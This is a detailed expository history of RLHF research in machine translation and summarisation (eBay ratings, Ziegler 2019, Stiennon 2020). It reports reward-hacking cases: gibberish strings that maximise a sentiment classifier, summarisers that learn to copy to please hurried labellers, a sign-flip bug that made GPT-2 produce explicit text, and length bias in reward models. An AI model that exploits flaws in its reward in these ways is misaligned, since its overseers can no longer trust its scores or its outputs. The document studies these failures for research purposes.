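Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues ran into this problem at the shopping site eBay in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018). Visitors to eBay's Spanish site had left 148,000 ratings, from one to five stars, on 69,412 machine-translated product titles. The researchers used these ratings to adapt a general English–Spanish translation system to product titles.

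The ratings had no measurable value for training. The starting system scored 28.38 BLEU. Training it directly on the ratings gave 28.19, as did training it on the same ratings randomly shuffled. A more elaborate method added a model trained to predict the ratings. The resulting system's predicted rating was higher, but its BLEU was unchanged and its translations needed more editing to match the references, because the rating model scored seriously flawed translations far too highly.

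To find out why, the researchers asked three bilingual annotators to rate 1,000 of the titles again. The annotators barely agreed, and their average ratings did not correlate with the users' ratings. Users gave one star to a title for bean seeds that the annotators rated 4.7. Kreutzer and colleagues pointed out that a user might be rating the product, the picture or the whole purchase, and that even experts struggle to grade a title that is just a string of keywords.

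Training the system to imitate the logged translations, combined with a reward for resembling them, raised BLEU to about 34. Here too the star ratings made no real difference. Using only five-star titles gave 34.35 and a random selection of the same size gave 34.16, so the system was learning from exposure to product titles rather than from people's ratings of them.

Search behaviour was more useful. When someone typed a Spanish query and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded the system for using the query's words in its translation. Those words show what the customer would call the product, although the click itself is a weak sign of a good translation. The share of title words that matched the query rose to 68%, compared with 63% for the best system trained without this reward. BLEU rose slightly, to 34.5.

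### Ratings against comparisons

The disappointing result at eBay led to a more careful experiment. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) measured how consistent human judgements were, how well a model could learn them, and how much that model improved a translation system. They did this separately for ratings and comparisons.

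The researchers used 800 English translations of sentences from German TED talks, 400 from each of two systems, one general and one adapted to TED talks. They chose pairs of translations that were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen people rated single translations from one to five. Fourteen others saw the pairs and chose the better translation or said they had no preference. All were university students fluent in both languages. A quarter of the items appeared twice to test whether each person judged them consistently.

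The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

| Judgements | Agreement between raters | Raters' agreement with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Standardised five-point ratings | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Comparisons | 0.24 | 0.51 |

Standardising means subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores, which removes the difference between strict and lenient raters, but there is no such correction for comparisons. Participants found comparisons slightly easier than ratings, as is often claimed. With so few people, the difference in self-agreement was not statistically significant, so the study did not confirm the common claim that comparisons are also more consistent. Raters disagreed most about pairs in which both translations were similar and contained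 errors. Keeping only the more consistent participants raised agreement to 0.51 for eight people giving ratings and 0.39 for five making comparisons.

The next step was to fit a reward model to each kind of judgement. For the ratings, this was ordinary regression. The model minimised the average squared difference between its prediction $\hat{r}(y_i)$ and the human score $r(y_i)$, which was the average of the standardised ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

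$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r(y_i) - \hat{r}(y_i)\big)^2$$

For the comparisons, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry loss, with the share of raters who preferred each translation as the target. Because 800 translations are very few for training a neural network, they added 90,000 other translations with automatic scores and drew four-fifths of the training batches from these.

They tested both models on new translations by comparing the predicted reward with the number of edits needed to turn each translation into the reference. A good reward model should show a strong negative correlation, but both correlations were weak, at −0.22 for the model trained on ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on comparisons. Restricting the data to the most consistent raters improved the ratings model slightly but did not help the comparisons model.

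Finally, they used each reward model to train the general translation system by reinforcement learning, with five sampled translations per sentence. Their sampling favoured words to which the system already gave high probability, to keep it from producing translations unlike those the reward model had learned from. The KL penalty serves a similar purpose. BLEU rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the reward model trained on ratings, and to 27.8 with the one trained on comparisons. Training directly on the 800 rated translations, with no reward model, reached only 27.5. The benefit of being able to score any number of new translations apparently outweighed the reward model's errors.

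A gain of 1.1 BLEU from 800 translations is a good result for so little data, though the system's score remained well below the 32.5 it reached when it could check every sampled translation against a reference. Other automatic metrics showed the same pattern, but nobody asked people whether the translations had improved.

Ratings worked better than comparisons, even though most later RLHF for language models uses comparisons. Unreliable raters don't seem to explain the difference, because ratings still did better, by 28.2 to 27.8, when the researchers replaced the human judgements with error-free ones computed from reference translations. A more likely reason is that 800 ratings contain more information than 400 comparisons of the same translations. A comparison also doesn't show whether both translations are good or both are bad. The difference might shrink or reverse with far more data,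 and an experiment of this size can't show whether ratings are better for other tasks.

A year later, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) took a similar step in summarisation. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, they fitted a reward model to human ratings of 2,500 summaries. The model took only the article and the summary as input, so it needed no reference summary. Its scores agreed with human ratings better than earlier metrics did, and people preferred summaries from a system trained on this reward to those from one trained on ROUGE. This addressed the fault that Paulus and colleagues had found by changing the reward instead of adding an imitation loss.

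### Whether the reward mattered

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned whether the reward had anything to do with the gains in translation. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, they refined a German–English system with a reward based on BLEU, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, the score rose to 30.72.

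A constant reward produces an expected update of zero, but Choshen and colleagues argued that in practice it makes the model's most likely words even more likely. Suppose one word has a probability of 90% and another 10%. On average, nine draws out of ten produce the first word and raise its probability a little. The tenth produces the second word and lowers the first word's probability a lot. These effects cancel out over many draws, but a translation system rarely trains on the same context more than a handful of times, so in most contexts only the small increases occur. This sharpens the distribution, which earlier work had found can by itself improve scores for generated text.

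Their second argument was that reinforcement learning can hardly raise the probability of a word that the model seldom samples. In a simulation with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, they gave the best token twice the reward of other likely ones. It became the most probable token within 100,000 steps only if it had started as the second most probable. In the real system, when the correct token was not the most probable, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time. If this were a complete account, human feedback could do little more than select among outputs that were already likely.

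Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that Choshen and colleagues had tested a case in which there was little to learn, since the system had already trained on the same kind of text. They ran their own experiments both on familiar text and on a new domain. On familiar text, no method gained much more than half a BLEU point. The new domain was TED talks, for a system pretrained on other material:

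| Training | BLEU on the new domain |
|---|---|
| Pretrained system | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient with real rewards | 22.62 |
| The same, with an average-reward baseline | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on references | 29.38 |

Minimum risk training samples several translations of each sentence, five in this case, and shifts probability toward those with higher scores. Choshen and colleagues had proved that this method does not maximise the expected reward, but it worked best here.

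The constant reward sharpened the distribution at least as much as the real rewards did, but did not improve the translations. With a lower learning rate it gained only 0.09 BLEU, so sharpening cannot explain gains of four to seven points. BLEU is never negative, so subtracting a baseline provides the negative rewards that training needs to make poor translations less likely. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that the baseline also helped raise correct words that the model had ranked low.

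Kiegeland and Kreutzer answered the broader charge that rewards make no difference, but part of the criticism still holds. Both groups found small gains on familiar text, and both used BLEU instead of human judgement. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also agreed that reinforcement learning would fail from a random start, because the model would never sample a translation worth rewarding. They thought it was most useful where people can supply scores but not reference translations, and where a model can first learn from existing text.

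## Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences, 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, combined a learned reward, as in the Atari experiments, with the KL penalty from Jaques and colleagues. They applied both to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had pretrained on web pages.

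They chose four tasks. In two, the model continued a passage from a book, and people judged whether the continuation was "positive and happy" or "vividly descriptive". In the other two, it summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, or posts from Reddit. The Reddit dataset is called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), after the label that users put on summaries of their own posts.

For the style tasks, the researchers first fine-tuned GPT-2 on books by next-token prediction. They trained their main summarisers with reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, without supervised fine-tuning, so these models never trained on the human-written summaries in either dataset.

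### Choosing the best of four

Freelancers working through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, saw a prompt with four outputs and picked the best one. Reading a prompt such as an article takes time, and offering four outputs instead of two yields more information per reading. An earlier version of the project had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but, as in earlier studies, raters used the scale differently and their standards drifted. When most scores were 7 or 8, a careless worker could also pass the quality checks by always giving a typical score.

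With $y_b$ for the output that the person picked out of $y_0$ to $y_3$, the loss for the reward model $r$ is

$$L(r) = -\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

(The paper's equation omits the minus sign.) With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. If the four outputs score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the model gives the first a 48% chance of being the favourite. The loss is about 0.74 if the person picks it and 1.74 if they pick another.

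The reward model started as a copy of the language model with a new final layer. The researchers trained it for only one pass through the labels, because there were so few that a second pass risked overfitting. They then shifted and scaled its scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on outputs from the original language model.

The policy and the reward model started from the same language model, so the researchers also tried to combine them into a single network with two kinds of output. This would have saved computation, and the reward model might have improved along with the policy, making it harder to exploit. Several attempts failed because the policy learned from two million outputs while the reward model had at most 60,000 labels. Keeping the network good at both tasks required many passes over the labels, which caused it to overfit to them.

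### The penalised reward

PPO did not train on the reward model's score alone. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\rho$ for the frozen reference model, the reward was

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

On average, the deduction equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence. If training has made an output ten times as likely, the deduction for it is $2.3\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used for the news articles, the output has to score at least 0.23 standard deviations higher to offset the deduction.

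Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied, and it keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

To see what happens without the KL penalty, the researchers trained a model on a reward they could compute exactly, the score from a classifier that tells positive product reviews from negative ones. The model answered different prompts with the same string, which began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated this 99.97% likely to be positive. Replacing the KL penalty with only a bonus for variety still produced gibberish, so keeping the model close to the reference model was what kept the text readable.

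A fixed $\beta$ had a practical drawback. Runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended up at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the researchers therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$ after each update:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t, \rho) - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

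If the target is 6 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural) and the policy is at 9, it has overshot by 50%. The clip function cuts this to 20%, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. At that rate, which is the maximum, $\beta$ doubles in 35 updates, and a style run had about 2,000 updates. The targets were 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment, while the summarisers used a fixed $\beta$. A library from the machine-learning framework PyTorch still offers this controller and cites the 2019 paper.

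### The best possible policy

For any reward and any $\beta$, there is an exact formula for the policy that earns the most penalised reward:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, rearrange the formula to give $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$ and substitute that into the average penalised reward. The $\rho$ terms cancel, leaving

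$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{opt}}\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second costs nothing only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{opt}}$, so $\pi_{\text{opt}}$ is the best policy.

Take a prompt with three possible outputs:

| | Reward | Reference model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
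| Output A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Output B | 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Output C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Average reward | | 0.40 | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.34 | 1.21 |

With $\beta = 1$, the weight of C is $0.1 \times e^2$, or about 0.74. The three weights sum to 1.98, so C gets a probability of 0.37. Halving $\beta$ squares the factor $e^{r/\beta}$, and C then gets most of the probability. Because the formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, an output that the reference model would never produce stays at zero however high its reward.

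As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this collapse would be a fault even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a language model should be able to write more than one thing. They concede that a summariser may need only its best output, but argue that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is. They interpret the reference model as a prior belief about text, the reward as evidence, and $\pi_{\text{opt}}$ as the updated belief. This view distinguishes two ways training can go wrong, since the target distribution may be bad or the algorithm may fail to reach it.

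Ziegler and colleagues had already measured the second kind of failure. Using the review classifier as the reward and a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, they drew many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate the reward at the optimum. After two million continuations, the length of their main runs, PPO's reward was still well below this estimate. Longer training closed most of the gap. The check works only at small divergences from the reference model, because at larger ones the good outputs are too rare to appear in a sample of practical size.

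Direct preference optimisation (DPO) later used this formula to remove the reinforcement learning stage, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof in work on black-box agents.

### Style took 5,000 labels

For the style tasks, the labellers chose among continuations of about one sentence. To evaluate the trained models, three people compared outputs on each of 1,024 new passages, and the majority vote decided the winner. The model trained on 5,000 labels beat the original on 88% of passages for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. It did almost as well as models trained on 20,000 labels, winning 48% and 47% of passages against them. Performance dropped only with fewer than 5,000 labels. The researchers pointed to earlier work in which a pretrained model learned to classify sentiment from very few examples, so the reward model perhaps had little left to learn.

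The comparison with the review classifier is more interesting because a classifier needs no new labels. People preferred the model trained on human choices to the classifier-trained model in 77% of cases. In one passage, a character called Ailia gets up to face a man called Gunnar. The classifier-trained model continued with "I love this. I love this whole room," which sounds like a hotel review. The model trained on human choices had Gunnar smile at Ailia and wait for her to smile back.

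### The summarisers learned to copy

Summarisation took far more labels, up to 60,000 for each dataset. The researchers compared the result with the original GPT-2, a supervised model trained on the datasets' human-written summaries, a model that had supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, and the simple method of copying the first three sentences. The 60,000-label model won these shares of the comparisons:

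| Compared with | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. They liked the opening three sentences of the source text even more, choosing them over the human-written summaries by 97% to 3% on TL;DR. ROUGE gave a different ranking. On the news articles, the 60,000-label model averaged 28.7 across three ROUGE scores, below the supervised model's 31.1.

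The model had become what the researchers called a "smart copier". OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post by the same team, lists how many of the sentences in each set of summaries were new, from which the share of copied sentences follows. The team also checked 30 summaries per model and dataset for statements that the source did not support:

| Summaries from | Sentences copied, TL;DR | Sentences copied, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/Daily Mail |
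|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Reinforcement learning, 60,000 labels | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

A sentence copied whole from an article usually stays true, whereas the supervised models wrote fluent paraphrases that often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that made them false. The copying model was also somewhat selective. Its summaries began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the article opened with a preamble such as a photo caption. However, the original GPT-2 skipped preambles too, so the model may not have learned this from the labellers.

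### Why the labellers preferred copies

The labelling instructions partly explain the copying. They described a summary as bad if it included information that wasn't in the text, but did not discourage copying. GPT-2 copied occasionally from the start. Because its copies were accurate and most of its own sentences were not, labellers picked the copies and training reinforced them.

That doesn't explain why people also preferred copies to the human-written summaries. A few of those were poor. One, for a long post about a musician, reads in full "Emma music gud yes very love magic". But the researchers thought the human-written summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. They concluded that labellers, who wanted to work fast, were taking a shortcut by selecting summaries that copied. Checking that a sentence appears in the article is easier than judging a paraphrase, which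 requires understanding both texts.

The figures on agreement give this some support. The chance that two people pick the same output out of four is 25% if both choose at random:

| Who is compared | Sentiment | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

On sentiment, labellers agreed with the researchers somewhat more than with each other. On TL;DR, they agreed more with each other, as one would expect if they shared a rule that the researchers did not. The figures involving researchers come from only 100 questions per task, with a margin of about five points, so this is suggestive at best. Even the researchers disagreed with each other four times in ten. A person choosing among four flawed summaries has to decide whether a missing point is worse than a clumsy sentence, and people can disagree about that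 in good faith. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labellers to describe or correct a problem in a summary, since two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both exist.

Scale's labellers also did the final evaluations, under the same instructions as in training. The researchers called this "perilous", because any labelling quirk the model had learned to exploit would also raise its test score. The 96% is good evidence that the method can fit a model to its labellers' choices, but not that the summaries were better than the human-written ones.

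### Collecting labels during training

Christiano and colleagues had found that a reward model trained only on early behaviour can fail once the agent improves. Ziegler and colleagues therefore collected labels for the summarisers throughout training. The system paused whenever the labels fell behind schedule. Of the labels due after the start of a run, three-quarters had to be in by the midpoint. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during training, each time starting from the original language model and using all the labels collected so far.

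They also trained summarisers on 60,000 labels that covered only the original GPT-2's outputs. People preferred the models trained with continuous labelling 64% of the time on TL;DR and 65% on the news articles. These results may be less firm than they look, because on TL;DR the 60,000-label model lost 60% to 40% to one trained on half as many labels. That loss is hard to explain except as luck in training, and it is almost as large as the difference attributed to continuous labelling. On the style tasks, the two ways of collecting labels did equally well.

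Continuous labelling was also difficult to run. A bug in data collection, reward modelling or policy training broke the whole system, and the parts were hard to test separately. Labels had to come back within about 30 minutes, so a bad worker's answers could be used to train the reward model before anyone caught them. Scale tested its freelancers by mixing in questions whose answers trusted labellers had agreed on. These questions all used outputs from the original model, so they became distinguishable from the real ones as the policy changed. The researchers blamed data quality for the limits of their results. They planned to work in batches instead, freezing the reward model while the policy trained and then collecting labels on the new policy's outputs.

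### The sign-flip bug

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally produce nonsense, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language while it was trained to produce the text that people would rate lowest. Because the team had told labellers to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt.

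OpenAI has not published the faulty code. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of a 2024 video, offers a plausible reconstruction in which the error occurred in two places. If the penalty was first added instead of subtracted, and the total then had its sign reversed, the result is

$$-\Big(r(x,y) + \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\Big) = -r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

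The reward changed sign once, so it was reversed, but the penalty still worked as intended because it changed sign twice. The labellers could not correct the model by giving its outputs low ratings, because the lower they rated a kind of text, the more the model produced it.

The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem after training had finished. They suggested a mechanism that would let any labeller halt training, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop the production line.

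In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion, one participant asked whether the same mistake in a far more capable system could lead to the worst possible outcome rather than a harmless failure. The main reply was that people would notice and switch the system off, and that a system trained from scratch on a reversed objective would most likely fail to learn at all. Neither point fits the GPT-2 case very well, because nobody stopped the run, and the model could already write, so the reversed reward produced coherent text. The case does support a more modest point from the discussion, that ordinary care with the code could have prevented the error.

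### Attempts to repeat the results

OpenAI released its code for training on labels collected in advance, along with the smaller model and some of the labels. Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024), in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the system in newer software and matched the original learning curves on both style tasks almost exactly. They also documented implementation choices that the original paper omits or barely mentions. For example, the code applies the KL penalty at every token but adds the reward model's score only at the last one.

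Training on summarisation went badly. One run took almost four days, and although the reward rose, the copying behaviour did not appear. Given a post about a pregnancy and a family quarrel, the model repeatedly wrote "We're dating now". The reward model scored this output at 2.09, about two standard deviations above the average for the original model's outputs. Huang and colleagues called the training brittle and did not pursue it.

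*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes an attempt to use the code on folk tunes written as text. At first, every tune got a reward of −1, because the code gave that score to any output without a full stop in the right place, and the musical notation hardly uses full stops. The rule was meant to make the model finish its sentences. After the author removed it and collected about 7,400 ratings over 23 rounds of training, the tuned model won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons with the untuned one. The author suspected that there were too few ratings, and found that the reward model was easy to fool. One proposal was to drop the policy and reinforcement learning, and adjust the text directly by following the reward model's gradient.

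## Summarisation from human feedback, 2020–2021

The 2019 summarisation models had learned to copy from the source text because hurried labellers chose summaries that did so. Stiennon and colleagues, an OpenAI team that included six of the eight people behind the 2019 paper, tried again in 2020. They kept the reward model, PPO and the KL penalty, but changed the labelling process, the starting model and the size of the networks.

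This time they trained only on Reddit posts. From about three million posts with TL;DR summaries, they kept 123,169 that a general reader could follow and that had summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. The limits were meant to keep summary length from affecting the results. They also improved the quality of the data, since summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor. About two-thirds of the posts concern relationships.

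### What changed after 2019

In 2019, careless work had been hard to catch because labels were collected while the policy trained, so Stiennon and colleagues sent labellers large batches of comparisons. After each batch, they retrained the reward model on all the data collected, trained new policies and sampled more summaries to compare. Over four generations of reward model, the data grew from about 11,000 comparisons to 64,832. They had no fixed plan for which summaries to pair. A little under a quarter of the final comparisons included a summary from a policy trained with PPO, while the rest used human-written summaries, supervised models and samples that a reward model had picked out. To check whether labelling standards were drifting, they repeated a comparison between the supervised model and the human-written summaries in most batches, and the result hardly changed.

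According to its blog post on the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors as labellers and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, so they had less reason to rush. New labellers practised on shared comparisons, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team answered questions in a chat room, discussed disagreements on video calls and dismissed the weakest performers. Before reading a post, labellers wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed summaries that made sense only to someone who had read the post.

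The third change was to start from a supervised model. In 2019, labellers had seen little accurate text from the pretrained GPT-2 except copied sentences. Stiennon and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on the human-written summaries, then used the result to initialise both the policy and the reward model. The supervised model was also the reference for the KL penalty, so the penalty kept the policy close to a model that already summarised in its own words. By a measure based on shared two-word sequences, 46% of the final 6.7-billion-parameter model's text overlapped with the post, compared with 49% for its supervised starting point and 61% for the pretrained model.

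Labellers now chose between two summaries instead of four. The paper doesn't explain the change, but Ziegler and colleagues had complained that even honest labellers found it hard to compare four flawed summaries, and that this made bad labellers hard to spot. Labellers also rated their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the reward model was trained only on which summary they preferred.

In 2019, a single network had served as both policy and value network. Early in training, updates meant to improve its predictions of reward could damage its ability to write. Stiennon and colleagues used two separate networks, which took more memory but earned clearly more reward. They started the value network as a copy of the reward model, so it didn't have to learn from scratch which summaries score well.

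Finally, the models grew from 774 million parameters to 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion, with a design similar to that of GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2. The supervised models in 2019 had made mistakes when paraphrasing, and a larger model should make fewer. Reinforcement learning on the 6.7B model took about 320 GPU-days.

The researchers tested the effects of model size and the separate value network, but not of better labelling or collecting labels in batches. It is therefore hard to tell how much each change contributed to the improvement over 2019.

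### Did the labellers now agree with the researchers?

The raw agreement rates from the two projects can't be compared directly, because guessing gets the same answer as another person half the time with two options and only a quarter of the time with four:

| | Chance | Labeller and researcher | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, best of four | 25% | 38% | 61% |
| 2020, better of two | 50% | 77% | 73% |

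A rough correction is to divide the margin over chance by the largest possible margin. For two researchers, this gives 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020, so the task was about as debatable as before. For a labeller and a researcher, it rises from 0.17 to 0.54. (Another passage in the 2019 paper gives 46% instead of 38%, which would change the 0.17 to 0.28.) The 77% comes from pairs written by the 1.3B supervised model. The estimate for the whole training set is 73%, which still matches the researchers' agreement with each other.

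Agreement with researchers is a reasonable goal for labellers who judge summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues warned that it would not be reasonable for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do, and suggested hiring labellers from the groups the model would affect.

Part of the disagreement arose because some pairs were hard to judge. On the hardest pairs, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time, rising to 95% after discussion. A majority vote of three labellers matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller, but the team usually preferred to spend its money on more pairs. Discarding low-confidence labels, or the work of less reliable labellers, made the reward model worse.

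Gooding and Mansoor reached a similar conclusion from the same data in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They built training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from those that several people had judged. In one comparison, between summaries about a road trip, 22 votes split evenly, while in another, about dating a married man, all 22 went to the same summary. A reward model trained on a mixture of easy and contested pairs was more accurate than one trained only on the pairs with the highest agreement, and training only on the most contested pairs produced the worst model. A random selection did nearly as well as the mixture, so filtering the data by agreement may be unnecessary.

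In 2019, labellers had overwhelmingly preferred the opening sentences of a text to its human-written summary. The trained labellers of 2020 gave such extracts poor marks on Reddit posts, but still preferred the first three sentences of news articles. To find out why, the researchers reviewed a sample of 143 judgements, including 20 in which the labeller had strongly favoured the opening. Thirteen of those 20 human-written summaries left out a key point, often because the writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The labellers of 2019 therefore had some reason to prefer the opening sentences, at least for news.

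### Better summaries, and longer ones

People preferred the 1.3B model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The 6.7B model trained on feedback reached about 70%.

In one post, a 20-year-old asks for tips before a first ever date, which will begin with a bicycle ride to the beach. The supervised 6.7B model's summary mentions the date and the beach. The summary from the model trained on feedback also mentions the cycling and the nerves, and says that this is a first date. The example is typical, since feedback improved coverage most, meaning how much of the important information a summary contains. Labellers gave 45% of this model's summaries a perfect overall score, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the human-written summaries.

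Covering more takes more words, and the models had drifted towards the 48-token limit. To separate length from quality, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the human choices. It amounts to a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(q_A - q_B + \gamma \log \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\Big)$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the quality of the two sources, such as a model and the human writers, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $\gamma$ is how much labellers favour longer summaries. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term and lowers the 6.7B model's 70% to about 65%. Length explains about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

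The researchers then gave the models news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without any further training. Labellers scored the summaries from 1 to 7:

| Summaries from | Average length (characters) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B, feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human writers | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5 (11B), supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |
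| First three sentences | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback model's summaries came close in quality to those of a model trained on news summaries, though they were little more than half as long, so what it had learned about summarising was not specific to relationship advice. OpenAI also claims that, after adjusting for length, its summaries rate higher than the human-written ones. That claim is weaker, because the two sets overlap little in length and the human-written news summaries have the faults described above.

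The human-written summaries of Reddit posts were also a modest standard, since the posters had written them quickly for other users. Collecting the training labels had taken thousands of hours, and the team could not spend as many again on carefully written summaries for a supervised model to imitate. The results therefore show that training on feedback beat imitating Reddit users, but they leave open whether it would beat imitating good writers.

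### What the reward model had learned

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, increasing the comparisons from 8,000 to 64,000 gains a little over three points, about as much as making the model four times larger. Trained on all the data, the 6.7B model came close to the accuracy of a single person.

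The researchers tested whether the reward model was sensitive to changes in meaning by swapping the roles of the people in a summary, so that, for example, the person who was left became the one who left. The 6.7B model preferred the original 97% of the time. Labellers also made small edits to improve summaries. The model preferred the edited version 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time.

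Labellers favoured longer summaries, and the reward model had a stronger bias towards length than they did. When an edit improved a summary but made it shorter, people preferred the edited version about 76% of the time, but the model scored it higher only 63% of the time (66% in a more detailed breakdown in the paper). When an improvement added length, both favoured the edited version about 89% of the time.

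Some artificial tests revealed cruder flaws. The 6.7B model scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time. The 1.3B model often scored a summary higher if it ended with "What should I do?", even on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. It presumably learned this from the many posts that do ask for advice.

ROUGE, the word-overlap metric, matched labellers' preferences less often as the summaries got better. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from the supervised models, but on pairs from the 6.7B feedback model its agreement was 50%, the same as chance. Picking the summary that a supervised model rated more probable agreed with labellers about 54% of the time on the first set of pairs and just under 50% on the second. The 6.7B reward model's agreement also fell, from about 70% to 62%, but two labellers agreed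 with each other on only about 60% of the second set.

The researchers also tested each metric as a target, using best-of-$n$ sampling. They drew up to 2,048 summaries from the supervised model and kept the one with the highest score, with no further training. Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping sooner, and at a much lower level of quality, than selecting by any of the reward models.

Best-of-n also offered an alternative to reinforcement learning. Its KL divergence from the supervised model is given by

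$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 5.2 nats for $n = 512$. The final PPO policies were at 14 and 18 nats. At the same average reward, people judged the two methods' summaries to be about equally good, so PPO's greater distance from the supervised model bought no extra quality. Its advantage is that the trained policy has to write only one summary per post, whereas best-of-n has to write hundreds.

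### Training too hard on the reward

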